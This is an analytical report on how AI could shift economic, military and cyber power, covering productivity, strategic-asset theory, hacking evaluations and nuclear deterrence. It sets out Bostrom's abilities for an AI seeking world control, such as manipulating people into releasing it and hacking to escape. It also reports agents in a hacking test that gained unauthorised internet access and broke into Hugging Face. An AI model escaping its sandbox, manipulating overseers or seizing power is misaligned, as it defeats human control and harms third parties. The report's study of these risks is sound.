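AI research may have reached 20 per cent automation first, as Davidson predicted. Anthropic reported that AI completed 26 per cent of the company's research and development work in August 2026. This is the nearest available figure, but it covers work completed at one company rather than the value of all the tasks AI could do. Davidson gave a 30 per cent chance that AI research would go from 20 per cent to full automation within three years, and a 70 per cent chance that it would within ten. If Anthropic's figure is comparable, the three-year period would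 end in 2029.

### American growth in 2026

In the third quarter of 2026, American businesses outside farming increased their output at an annual rate of 4.9 per cent without any increase in hours worked. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), this was the fastest growth in output per hour since 2020. But quarterly figures vary a lot. Over the whole year, output per hour rose by 2.4 per cent, compared with a long-run average of 2.2 per cent since 1947. The agency's first estimate for the year, in November, was 2.1 per cent (*Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*), so the revision of 0.3 percentage points was larger than the 0.2-point difference from the long-run average.

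Output per hour has grown by an average of 2.3 per cent a year since late 2019, up from 1.5 per cent in the previous business cycle. AI may have contributed recently, but for several of those years it could do little useful work. The study of AI use in August 2024 implied that AI had raised productivity by between 0.125 and 0.875 per cent. An effect in the lower half of that range would be almost impossible to see in national figures.

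There is no sign yet that progress in software has spread to factories, where output per hour fell by 0.1 per cent over the year. Income per person in America is also growing much more slowly than in Jones and Tonetti's faster simulation, where it was already growing by 4.2 per cent a year in 2020. This doesn't rule out explosive growth later.

Workers' share of business output fell to 52.7 per cent, the lowest since the series began in 1947. Over the year, hourly pay after inflation rose by 0.7 per cent, much less than output per hour. Automation would lower workers' share, since more of the income would go to the owners of machines. But Jones and Tonetti find that capital's share of income had already risen from 33 per cent in 2000 to 42 per cent in 2023, so AI can't be the main cause of the long decline. The decline still matters for power, because a government that taxes mainly wages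 would lose revenue as income moved to the owners of capital.

### Change through many small improvements

AI could transform an economy by doing existing tasks at a steadily lower cost, even if it never did anything as striking as curing cancer. In Jones and Tonetti's account of past automation, a firm replaces a person with a machine at about the point where the two cost the same, so the switch itself saves almost nothing. The gain comes afterwards, because machines improve faster than people. If a task initially costs $100 either way and machines improve 3.6 per cent a year faster than people, the machine will do it for about $70 after ten years and $49 after twenty, while the person will still cost $100.

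Each saving of this kind is small, but the savings add up when machines take on thousands of tasks. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if machines had never spread beyond the tasks they did in 1950, American business would have lost at least 87 per cent of its productivity growth between then and 2023. With a lower value of σ, the figure is at least 57 per cent.

Because of weak links, a modest improvement across all tasks can raise output more than a huge improvement in only some of them. On Jones and Tonetti's assumptions, AI that made every task 20 per cent more productive would raise output by 20 per cent, slightly more than AI that made a third of the economy infinitely productive and left the rest unchanged.

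Small differences in growth also accumulate. If AI raised a country's growth from 2 to 3 per cent a year, its economy would be 63 per cent larger after 50 years than it would otherwise have been. A rival that adopted AI more slowly could lose its position gradually, with no single breakthrough as a warning.

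## What makes a capability strategically important?

Governments often call a technology strategic when they mean only that it is advanced. In 1986, the US Department of Commerce reported a $2.6 billion trade deficit in high-tech industries, but its definition of those industries included makers of scales and cash registers (Ding and Dafoe, *The Logic of Strategic Assets*, 2020). A useful test must separate capabilities that could change the balance of power from those that are only impressive.

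### Importance, externality and nationalisation

Ding and Dafoe propose a formula for identifying the goods and technologies that need attention from the highest levels of government:

strategic level = importance × externality × nationalisation

Importance is how much an asset contributes to a country's economy or armed forces. An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people other than the decision-makers. It leads companies, or separate branches of the armed forces, to invest too little or accept too much risk. Nationalisation here means how far the externality affects one country more than its rivals, not state ownership.

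The three factors are multiplied together, so an asset that scores zero on any of them is not strategic. Ding and Dafoe illustrate this with simplified scores of 0 and 1.

| Asset | Importance | Externality | Nationalisation | Strategic level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steel since the 1990s | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ITER, a 35-nation nuclear fusion project | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Aircraft engines since 1945 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

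Modern armies need machine guns, but most countries can easily make or buy them, so they are not strategic. Fusion research might benefit everyone enormously, but the knowledge gained from ITER will spread to many countries.

Ding and Dafoe distinguish three kinds of strategic asset:

- Cumulative assets have high barriers to entry, because early producers gain experience or scale that latecomers struggle to match. Chinese makers of aircraft engines still lagged behind the leading producers despite government support.
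- Infrastructure assets benefit many other parts of the economy or armed forces. Between 1850 and 1890, American railways helped workers move, let factories serve larger markets and carried perishable food, and the railway companies could not capture all of these gains.
- Dependency assets have few substitutes and come from suppliers that an enemy could cut off. Before the First World War, Chile produced almost 80 per cent of the world's nitrates, which Germany needed for explosives. A British naval blockade stopped the shipments, and Germany might have lost much sooner if its chemists had not learned to make synthetic nitrogen.

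Oil belongs to all three kinds, and different kinds can justify opposite policies. When Winston Churchill considered converting the British navy from coal to oil, he had to weigh faster ships with a longer range against dependence on distant oilfields.

AI presents similar trade-offs. Ding and Dafoe think AI's infrastructure effects matter most, although governments have paid more attention to dependency, especially on chips. An American ban on selling chipmaking equipment to China may slow China's progress, but European and Japanese competitors may take the lost sales and use the revenue to catch up with American firms.

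The formula is a better guide to where governments should intervene than to how much power an asset confers. Nuclear weapons may score low on externality because states already manage them at the highest level, yet they affect the balance of power. The formula also assumes that countries are competing. A tool that let two rivals verify a treaty could prevent a war, but it would score low on nationalisation because both countries would benefit.

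### Why electricity mattered more than any electric weapon

A general purpose technology is one that keeps improving, has many different uses across industries, and becomes much more valuable as people invent other things to go with it. The steam engine, electricity and the computer all qualify. The screw does not, because it does only one job, even though almost every industry uses it.

*Engines of Power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2021) argues that general-purpose technologies such as electricity change military power differently than a new weapon does. Electricity gave armed forces wireless telegraphs, searchlights, submarines with electric motors and better systems for aiming guns. It also made factories more productive, which helped countries produce more of every weapon. These changes took decades, and no single invention accounted for most of them.

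The countries that gained most from electricity had strong electrical industries and plenty of trained engineers. Russia pioneered electronic countermeasures in combat in 1904. But it did not match Britain's 1910 level of electricity production per person until 1930, and its weak industry kept it from making full use of electricity elsewhere in its armed forces.

Other scholars expect AI to narrow the gap between countries. Michael Horowitz's *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018) argues that if commercial firms drive progress and military uses resemble civilian ones, advances will probably spread quickly to armed forces around the world. Countries that move first would then find it hard to keep their advantage.

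Both arguments could be right, because they concern different things. A country that copied a model in an afternoon would still have to build the data centres, train the engineers and reorganise the institutions it needed to use the model throughout its economy. The comparison with electricity would not hold if AI could do much of the engineering and training that adoption requires. A country with weak industry could then catch up faster than Russia did, provided it had enough compute.

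### The properties in Dafoe's agenda

Two capabilities can be equally powerful and have opposite effects on the risk of war or tyranny. Dafoe therefore listed properties that researchers should try to predict for each new kind of AI:

- Bias to offence or defence. A capability favours defence if, for a given goal, attacking costs more than defending.
- Bias to destruction. Some capabilities make it easy to destroy value but hard to capture it. A cyberattack that wipes a bank's records can ruin the bank without making the attacker any richer.
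- First-mover advantage. An actor may gain by being the first to develop a capability or the first to attack with it, and either kind of advantage encourages haste.
- Centralising or decentralising effect. A capability may concentrate power in fewer hands or spread it among more people.
- Political leaning. It may favour authoritarian or democratic government.
- Dual use. If peaceful and dangerous systems look alike during development and training, a government cannot easily restrict one without the other.
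- Transparency. Rivals find it easier to trust a system, or an agreement about it, if they can see how it works and what it is doing.
- Predictability. Governments can prepare better if they can foresee what a capability will do, when it will arrive and what will come before it.

Dafoe added that perceptions matter as well as facts. A government that wrongly believes a rival will soon be able to disarm it may still be tempted to attack first.

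The harm from a shift towards offence also depends on the starting balance between offence and defence. In the model in *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, countries are best off when defence has a large advantage, because a few weapons are enough to deter an attack. They are worst off when neither offence nor defence has a large advantage, because they need many weapons to keep the peace and any war that breaks out is large. When offence has a large advantage, countries fare somewhere between these two cases, because wars are likelier but shorter and cheaper. This result would not be reassuring if the short war destroyed a country, so it matters whether the capability is also biased towards destruction.

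### More investment can help attackers first and defenders later

AI could change the balance between attack and defence just by letting both sides do more of what they already do. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) studied what happens when both sides increase their efforts equally. Their main examples are invasions and zero-day flaws (software weaknesses the developers don't yet know about).

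Suppose a program has N flaws. An attacker finds A of them, a defender finds D of them, and each searches at random. The attacker can use only the flaws that the defender has missed, so the expected number of usable flaws is:

usable flaws = A × (N − D) ÷ N

| Flaws each side finds, out of 10 | Share the defender misses | Usable flaws |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 0.9 |
| 3 | 70% | 2.1 |
| 5 | 50% | 2.5 |
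| 8 | 20% | 1.6 |
| 10 | 0% | 0 |

At first, the attacker and defender mostly find different flaws, so better tools help the attacker. Once each side finds more than half of the flaws, further improvement helps the defender, who eventually finds them all.

The same thing happens along a border. Suppose an attacker could strike at any of ten places, each with room for 100 tanks, and needs more than twice the defender's force to break through. If each side has 200 tanks, the defender has to put 20 at each place. The attacker can send 100 to each of two places and lose 40 at each, so 120 tanks get through. If each side has 500 tanks, the defender has 50 at every place and none of the attacker's tanks get through.

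Garfinkel and Dafoe identify four conditions that together produce this pattern. A fully defended point must be safe, and the defender must eventually be able to protect every point fully. At lower levels of investment, the attacker must be able to find gaps. Finally, the attack as a whole must succeed if it gets through at any point, and only then.

Missile defence probably fails the second condition. If each interceptor has an 80 per cent chance of stopping its target and both sides fire ten missiles, two will get through on average. If both fire 100, the average rises to 20. The defender can't fix this by launching many more interceptors, because they would get in each other's way. Garfinkel and Dafoe are far from certain, but they think defensive drones might do better because drones can hover, coordinate and take on several attackers in turn.

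The software example depends heavily on its assumptions. If both sides use similar AI tools and find the same flaws, the defender does better than the table shows. But the table leaves out new flaws. If the program grows until it has 20 flaws and each side still finds eight, the number of usable flaws rises from 1.6 to 4.8. The table also counts a flaw as harmless once the defender has found it, though users may not receive the repair for weeks. The model gives a good reason to expect the balance to change over time, but it can't show when defenders would start to benefit.

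### Bostrom's six strategic abilities

Bostrom asked which abilities would most help an AI that was trying to take control of the world. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to his book, lists six:

- Intelligence amplification would let it improve its own intelligence.
- Strategising would help it achieve distant goals and overcome opposition.
- Social manipulation would help it win supporters and persuade people to release it from their control.
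- Hacking would let it steal money and computers, or escape.
- Technology research would give it weapons, surveillance systems and space transport.
- Economic productivity would earn it money to spend on everything else.

Most of these abilities would be just as useful to a government or company that controlled the AI. Bostrom counts an ability as a "superpower" only if it greatly exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of civilisation. An AI that outperformed every individual hacker would therefore not have a hacking superpower if the world's security teams, using their own AI, could still stop most of its attacks.

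An AI that was extremely good at AI research could use that skill to acquire the other five capabilities, which is a reason to rank intelligence amplification first among the six.

The computer scientist Ernest Davis doubts that more intelligence necessarily brings much more power. Bostrom, like Yudkowsky, used the growth of the human brain as evidence that it does. Davis replied that an earlier, much larger increase in brain size brought no comparable gain in power. He suggested that a superintelligent computer might be much cleverer than people without controlling them, as an elephant is much cleverer than a mouse without controlling it.

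A participant in the reading group suggested that humans may owe their power less to individual intelligence than to their ability to store knowledge and pass it on. This weakens Bostrom's evidence about intelligence but doesn't make AI less of a concern, because copies of a model can share what they learn far more easily than people can.

### How a modest lead could become decisive

Bostrom calls the most extreme form of superiority a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in technology and other resources large enough for complete world domination. *The Free World Must Prevail*, from Situational Awareness, predicts without qualification that superintelligence will give "a decisive economic and military advantage".

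According to Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a guide to Bostrom's book, Bostrom found that leading technology projects in the past were typically a few months to a few years ahead of their closest competitors. Leads of that length have rarely let anyone dominate the world, but they would give a bigger advantage if AI greatly accelerated progress.

Suppose two laboratories improve their AI at the same ordinary pace, with one six months behind the other. The leader then develops AI that makes its research ten times as fast. In the six months before its rival reaches the same point, the leader makes five years of ordinary progress.

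| Months after the leader speeds up | Leader's progress (ordinary years) | Rival's progress (ordinary years) | Gap (ordinary years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| 6 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 12 | 10 | 5 | 5 |

The gap stops growing once the rival speeds up too, but it doesn't close. If the pace instead doubled again after each laboratory's first six months of fast progress, the leader would be ten years ahead at the end of the first year. Given how much AI has improved since 2023, even a five-year gap would be very large.

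The result depends on the size of the speed-up. At the roughly doubled pace that METR estimated for Anthropic in 2026, a six-month lead would equal only about one year of ordinary progress.

### Why the lead might not last

The example assumes that the rival gets no faster for six months, but it could probably buy or copy some of the leader's tools. If these made its research five times as fast from the start, the gap after six months would be three years of ordinary progress instead of five. If the rival sped up tenfold on the same day as the leader, the gap would stay at half a year, which the rival could cover in less than three weeks. Grace notes that until AI does most of the work of improving itself, most of its improvement comes from the rest of the world, which is therefore probably advancing quickly too.

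In a related objection about scale, Christiano calculated that a team with a budget of $1 billion would need to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the rest of the world. By the same reasoning, a company that spent $13 billion a year, as OpenAI did on compute in 2025, would need to become about 770 times as productive. That is still an enormous gain, but the growth of AI companies has weakened the objection since 2014. A commenter on Grace's guide argued that a project wouldn't need to outproduce the whole economy if it could overpower the world's main armies. Christiano replied that war requires a lot of equipment and personnel, so governments would be more likely to seize a dominant company's assets than to lose to it.

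Secrets also leak. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* argues that spying tends to narrow the lead in a technological race, and that penalties for spying are lower in the private sector, where most AI development happens. Bostrom thought that even a rival watching closely might need months to change its approach. Stealing a finished model would save more time than stealing an idea, but the thief would still need enough chips to run it.

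Companies give some methods away by publishing open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Estimates of how far these lag behind the best closed models depend on the test:

| Source | What it compared | Average lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General capabilities index | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, since January 2026 | General capabilities index | 4 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6–7 months |
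| *How far behind are open models?* | Tests with public questions | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Tests with private questions | 8–10 months |

The longer lag on private tests suggests that public tests overstate open models' abilities, perhaps because developers tune their models to familiar questions. Even so, all of these estimates imply that a capability will become widely available within a year of its release, so a company or government can't count on keeping it to itself for long.

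A lag of a few months can still mean a large difference in ability. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) shows that in June 2026 the open model GLM-5.2 scored 51 on a general index, matching a closed model only 3.4 months older. But the best closed model at the time, Claude Fable 5, scored 60. If frontier progress became ten times as fast, a four-month lag would equal more than three years of progress at the earlier pace.

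Comparisons with released models also leave out companies' unreleased models. In November 2026 Anthropic's best internal model was about seven points ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 on the company's index. Epoch AI put the average gap between open and closed models at eight points. If the two scales are comparable, an open model could be about 15 points behind the best internal one. Open models therefore limit how long a leader can monopolise a given capability, but the leader can still have a stronger one.

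The leader would also have to turn better software into physical power. If a new weapon took three years to design and build, and a rival started six months later and worked equally fast, the leader would have the weapon to itself for only six months. Its advantage would then depend on how much it could do in that time.

An AI might not need to build everything itself. In the sixteenth century, Hernán Cortés and Francisco Pizarro each conquered an empire of millions with a few hundred Spanish soldiers, helped by disease and large numbers of local allies. Daniel Kokotajlo, commenting on Grace's guide, suggested that an AI could similarly take power by advising one side in a human war. This is a good reply to the claim that AI would need its own army, but a persuasive adviser would still depend on its allies' existing forces and continued trust.

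Together, these objections make it unlikely that a six-month lead at today's pace would produce a decisive advantage. They are much weaker if progress speeds up abruptly inside one organisation, its methods stay secret, and software alone can disable its rivals. Even then, the advantage would belong to whoever controlled the AI. Grace points out that AI could become more capable than all of humanity without giving anyone a decisive advantage, if many people and organisations controlled the copies.

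### Four capabilities compared

The table applies Dafoe's properties to four capabilities. The entries are provisional, and several could change as the technology spreads.

| Property | Automated AI research | Finding software flaws | Mass surveillance | Verifying agreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offence or defence | Could strengthen either | Offence at first, perhaps defence later | Helps rulers defend their position | Defence |
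| Bias to destruction | Low in itself | High | Low | Low |
| First-mover advantage | High | High until developers fix the flaws | Moderate | Low, as both sides must take part |
| Effect on concentration of power | Centralising if compute is scarce | Decentralising if open models can do it | Centralising | Small |
| Political leaning | Unclear | Unclear | Authoritarian | Unclear |
| Dual use | High | High | High | Moderate, as inspection tools can also spy |
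| Transparency | Low | Low | Partial | High if well designed |
| Predictability | Direction clear, timing uncertain | Tests give some warning | Fairly high | Low |

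## How far could AI hacking and codebreaking shift power?

Hacking is the clearest case so far of AI gaining a strategic capability before becoming fully general. In 2026, AI models broke into a well-protected test network without human help and found weaknesses in some of the mathematics that protects the internet. The best models still repeatedly failed picture questions that most people find easy. The year's events give some evidence of how long a lead in hacking lasts and whether defenders can keep up.

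### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not release it to the public. Under a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave the model to a few major technology companies so they could fix flaws in important software before attackers had similar tools. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, by the American think tank IAPS, calls this "differential access". According to Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026), Anthropic warned that the model had found tens of thousands of bugs across nearly every operating system.

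The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, also found an improvement. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model did somewhat better than its predecessors on self-contained hacking puzzles and much better on simulated multi-step attacks. It was the first model to complete The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network.

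Sceptics thought Anthropic was exaggerating. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* reports that some pointed to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which did equally well on many hacking benchmarks and had launched without causing a catastrophe. ProPakistani's *GPT 5.5 Reportedly Ahead of Anthropic’s Hyped Up Mythos in Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 solved 71.4 per cent of AISI's hardest puzzles and Mythos Preview 68.6 per cent, a difference within the margin of error. On this measure, Anthropic's lead had disappeared within four weeks.

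In Epoch AI's review, Chauvin, Barry and colleagues (2026) distinguished finding a flaw from turning it into a working attack. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend in developing attacks, and well ahead of GPT-5.5. The evidence on finding flaws was less clear, because reports of new flaws rose sharply during Project Glasswing but so did spending on the search, and nobody could tell how much of the rise was due to the spending.

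The model also needed less expert guidance than its predecessors. A person quoted in Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) said it could find more flaws from simpler instructions. Axios reports that early users still needed skilled people to direct the model and check its findings. In the spring, therefore, it mostly made experts more productive.

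### AISI's hardest simulated network

AISI then built a series of harder simulations. The hardest, Zero Energy, imitates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. It has much stronger security than The Last Ones, and its designers did not deliberately plant a way in. On 1 December 2026, AISI reported that two OpenAI models had taken control of the target systems in every completed run (*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*). An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. Zorz (2026) gives the time and cost of the successful runs in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*.

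| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All | 15.4 hours | $168 |

AISI gave the models a goal and no further help. They did their own security research and devised new methods, which AISI had not seen in its earlier simulations. But several conditions made the task easier than attacking a well-run company:

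- The network had no active defenders. It ran automated protection software, but no person or AI was responding to intrusions.
- AISI switched off the models' safeguards, so the results don't show what an ordinary customer could do with them.
- A configuration error gave the models better starting access than AISI had intended. They could reach protected internal systems without first breaking into other machines.
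- AISI had turned off one important Windows protection, and the software lacked the most recent security fixes.

The network was also small and used no cloud services, which is unusual today. It lacked the old, neglected systems that might make a real company easier to attack. AISI thinks larger budgets or human guidance could have improved the models' results.

The lack of active defenders is probably the most important limitation, though some real organisations are not much better defended. The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026) describes two authorised test attacks by CISA, the American cybersecurity agency. Its teams gained extensive control at both organisations, and only one security team detected and contained the initial intrusion. Attackers will therefore not always face an alert opponent, though two cases are too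 few to show how common this is.

Results were more mixed in tests on real software and hardware. Irregular, a company that tests AI security, reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model solved 39 per cent of the "Hard" challenges, compared with 17 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved an "Elite" challenge. The labels are only a rough guide to difficulty, since GPT-6 Astra solved a smaller share of the "Medium" challenges (30 per cent) than of the "Hard" ones.

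OpenAI classes a model's hacking ability as "Critical" if it can attack many hardened, real-world systems without human intervention, or can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given a high-level goal. In August, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. By September, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), the company said Astra had reached it and planned to limit the model's strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers at first. The Zero Energy result is consistent with that rating, although a simulation without defenders cannot confirm it.

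### Weaknesses in cryptography

Cryptography keeps data secret and lets computers check who sent a message or program. Much of it relies on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve in a reasonable time. Quantum computers may eventually solve some of these problems, so governments and companies have already begun moving to "post-quantum" standards based on different problems.

In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported two advances made with Mythos Preview. One seriously weakened HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme, and the other was a better attack on a deliberately simplified version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither result affected any system in use.

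On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said the weaknesses lay in the mathematics and had always existed. They told the US government, restricted access to the findings and published neither their methods nor the names of the affected algorithms.

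On 2 December, the National Security Agency (NSA), CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director confirmed that AI companies had made discoveries that "impact the security of some cryptographic systems currently in use". The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", according to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026). But in a separate notice that day, the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat", according to *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (The Rupture Brief, 2026). The NSA told operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography immediately.

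The two statements may be compatible. An attack could be too slow or expensive to endanger ordinary users and still matter for military secrets, which governments need to protect for decades. Otto (2026) reports in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that researchers also expect the attacks to improve.

The weaknesses do not affect America's post-quantum standards, which Anthropic and OpenAI say rely on different mathematics. NIST (2026), the agency that sets those standards, remains confident in them after assessing research Anthropic reported. Experts interviewed by Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. They spoke two days before the companies' announcement, but nothing in the announcement contradicts them.

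Outsiders can't judge how serious the weaknesses are without knowing which algorithms they affect. Both companies had expected to spend several more years moving to post-quantum cryptography but now intend to finish in the first half of 2027, which is some evidence that they take the problem seriously.

The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in July by Willison (2026), argued that this "could not be a better time for AI to get good at cryptanalysis", because the world was already replacing its old algorithms. But new algorithms can't protect messages that a spy agency has already recorded. If the weaknesses eventually let someone read old messages, governments with large archives of intercepted data would benefit most.

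The US government learned of the weaknesses early, which may give it an intelligence advantage over countries that did not. That advantage may not last, because two companies found weaknesses separately within a few months, and a laboratory in another country could plausibly do the same.

### Speed, scale and slow patching

AI helps attackers partly by making their work cheaper. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost, attacking 100 networks like Zero Energy would cost about $17,000. Real attacks would often cost more, but an attacker could run many at once without recruiting more experts. Just Security, an online journal, describes a future in which one deployment of autonomous agents does the work of a hacking organisation and attacks every bank or energy provider in a country at the same time.

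Attackers can also exploit the delay between the release of a security fix, or patch, and its installation. AI-assisted searches for flaws make this delay more important because they lead to more patches.

| Fixes published each month | Known flaws still open if installation takes 30 days | Known flaws still open if installation takes 3 days |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 100 |

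If developers fix ten times as many flaws, an organisation must install the fixes ten times as fast to avoid having more known flaws unpatched at once. Many of these flaws would be minor or irrelevant to its systems, but its staff would still have to work out which ones mattered.

Defenders also have less freedom than attackers to use AI. Martin's *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026) reports that Dave Chismon, a senior official at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, made this argument in September. A hospital that lets an AI agent change its computer systems has to worry about interrupting patients' care, while a criminal attacking the hospital does not.

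For several months, the predicted wave of attacks did not appear. In August, more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, warned that organisations had only months to prepare, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). Some signatories sell security products and so had a commercial interest in the warning. In early November, experts had still not seen attacks rise in line with the number of flaws developers were finding (Martin's *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026)).

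Three weeks later, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. According to Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026), the agency said attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. Their tools did only what a typical attacker could already do, but AI had made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. So far, the evidence points to a greater number of ordinary attacks on poorly protected organisations, and does not show that criminals can do what the best models did in AISI's tests.

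### First access and early repair

Defenders' main advantage is that AI companies can give them new models first, so software developers can search their own code before attackers have equally good tools. Cisco's security chief told Insurance Journal that Mythos Preview could scan code much faster and help experts reduce false alarms, leaving them more time for serious flaws. If developers find a flaw before releasing a program, users never have to install a fix for it.

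Developers have made use of this advantage. The head of the NCSC said in November that major technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and that the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had fixed more than a thousand in a month (Martin). These figures show that defenders are repairing software faster, but not how many flaws remain, which would determine whether attackers are running out of targets.

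Early access is useful only until open models catch up. In October, Epoch AI estimated that open models were six to seven months behind the best closed models at hacking. If that lag continues, open models could match GPT-6 Astra by about spring 2027. That may be enough time to repair a web browser that updates itself, but it is probably too little to replace old equipment in hospitals and water treatment plants.

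Chan and colleagues think attack and defence could keep pace with each other in largely digital fields such as this one, because AI can speed up both. This is plausible for finding flaws and writing fixes, but less so for installing them, which often depends on people and old machines. CSET, an American think tank, found no single answer to whether AI would favour attackers or defenders in its report *Anticipating AI's Impact on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025). AI could make large technology companies safer while making hospitals and local governments easier to attack.

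### Could hacking become a strategic weapon?

Cyberattacks have rarely had broad, lasting effects, although governments have long described them as strategic weapons. *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack* (Sulmeyer, RAND, 2026) gives three reasons: attackers struggle to predict what an operation will do, secrecy rules make operations hard to organise, and there are too few experts to carry out sophisticated attacks on a large scale. Sulmeyer argues that AI agents will make cyberattacks much more useful strategically, mainly by relieving the shortage of experts.

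The Zero Energy result supports this argument about experts. It is weaker evidence about prediction, because the models only had to gain control of certain systems. They did not have to predict the effects of shutting down a power grid, or keep it down while engineers tried to restore it.

Attacking many targets at once could still put great pressure on a government, even if each intrusion is ordinary. Suppose a country has enough specialists to restore ten hospitals a week. It could recover from an attack on ten hospitals in a week, but after an attack on 200, the last hospital would wait 20 weeks to be restored.

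Chan and colleagues warn that an intelligence explosion could let a state turn a modest lead in cyberspace into a decisive one, and that rivals might attack first to prevent this. At the 2026 pace of AI progress, such a lead would be hard to keep. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the American think tank CSIS, reports that most assessments put China slightly less than a year away from matching America's most capable hacking models, if it hasn't already.

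A short lead may tempt a state to act quickly. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) describes superiority in cyber conflict as fleeting, with advantage coming from using capabilities rather than possessing them. A missile can deter an enemy for decades without being fired, but a secret software flaw becomes worthless once the enemy repairs it. A government that expects to lose its lead therefore has a reason to break into rivals' networks early, even if it has no immediate plan to damage them. In a crisis, a rival might mistake the intrusion for preparation for war, especially if the intruders reached nuclear command systems.

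Military planners mostly expect cyberattacks to accompany other forms of force. CSIS's *Red Kraken* describes an exercise in which members of Congress faced an AI agent trained on Chinese military doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations. The scenario combined signs of an approaching cyberattack with a Chinese military exercise that effectively cut off Taiwan. In such a crisis, an attack that disrupted American ports or communications for only two weeks might matter a great deal. This is a good reason for armed forces to invest in cyber resilience, as RAND's *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette et al., 2026) recommends.

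Governments may also struggle to control their own AI agents. Chan and colleagues describe an incident in which OpenAI gave about 1,200 agents hacking tests to complete in isolation. The agents communicated through a makeshift message board, gained unauthorised internet access and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. If a government's agents broke into a foreign power's systems in a similar way, that government might have to explain an attack it never ordered.

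Spying could shift power for longer than sabotage, because a country can repair a damaged network but can't make weapon designs or diplomatic messages secret again once a rival has copied them.

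## Could AI change nuclear deterrence, battle or biological weapons?

A country with a commanding lead in AI would still face rivals that could destroy its cities. Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, noted in a March 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that America's economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, yet America has little leverage over Russia on matters that Russia's leaders consider vital. He and his co-author Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, expect nuclear weapons to keep limiting what a lead in AI can achieve, unless AI can remove a rival's ability to retaliate.

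### What an attacker would have to do

A second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate with devastating force after a nuclear attack. If two rivals both have it, attacking first would be suicidal, and neither needs to fire early to avoid losing its weapons. Countries protect their missiles by putting them in hardened silos, driving them around on trucks or hiding them in submarines. To escape retaliation, an attacker would have to destroy these weapons, stop the order to fire from reaching them, or shoot down whatever the victim launched.

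Destroying nearly all of an arsenal may not be enough. Suppose a country has 100 hidden launchers, and an attacker has the same independent chance of destroying each one.

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Expected survivors | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 0.003% |
| 99% | 1 | 37% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 90% |

Strategists disagree about how much partial success is worth. Most academics think that losing even a few cities would make victory meaningless. American policy has long favoured "damage limitation", on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing 20. AI could make damage limitation much more effective even if it never made a first strike safe.

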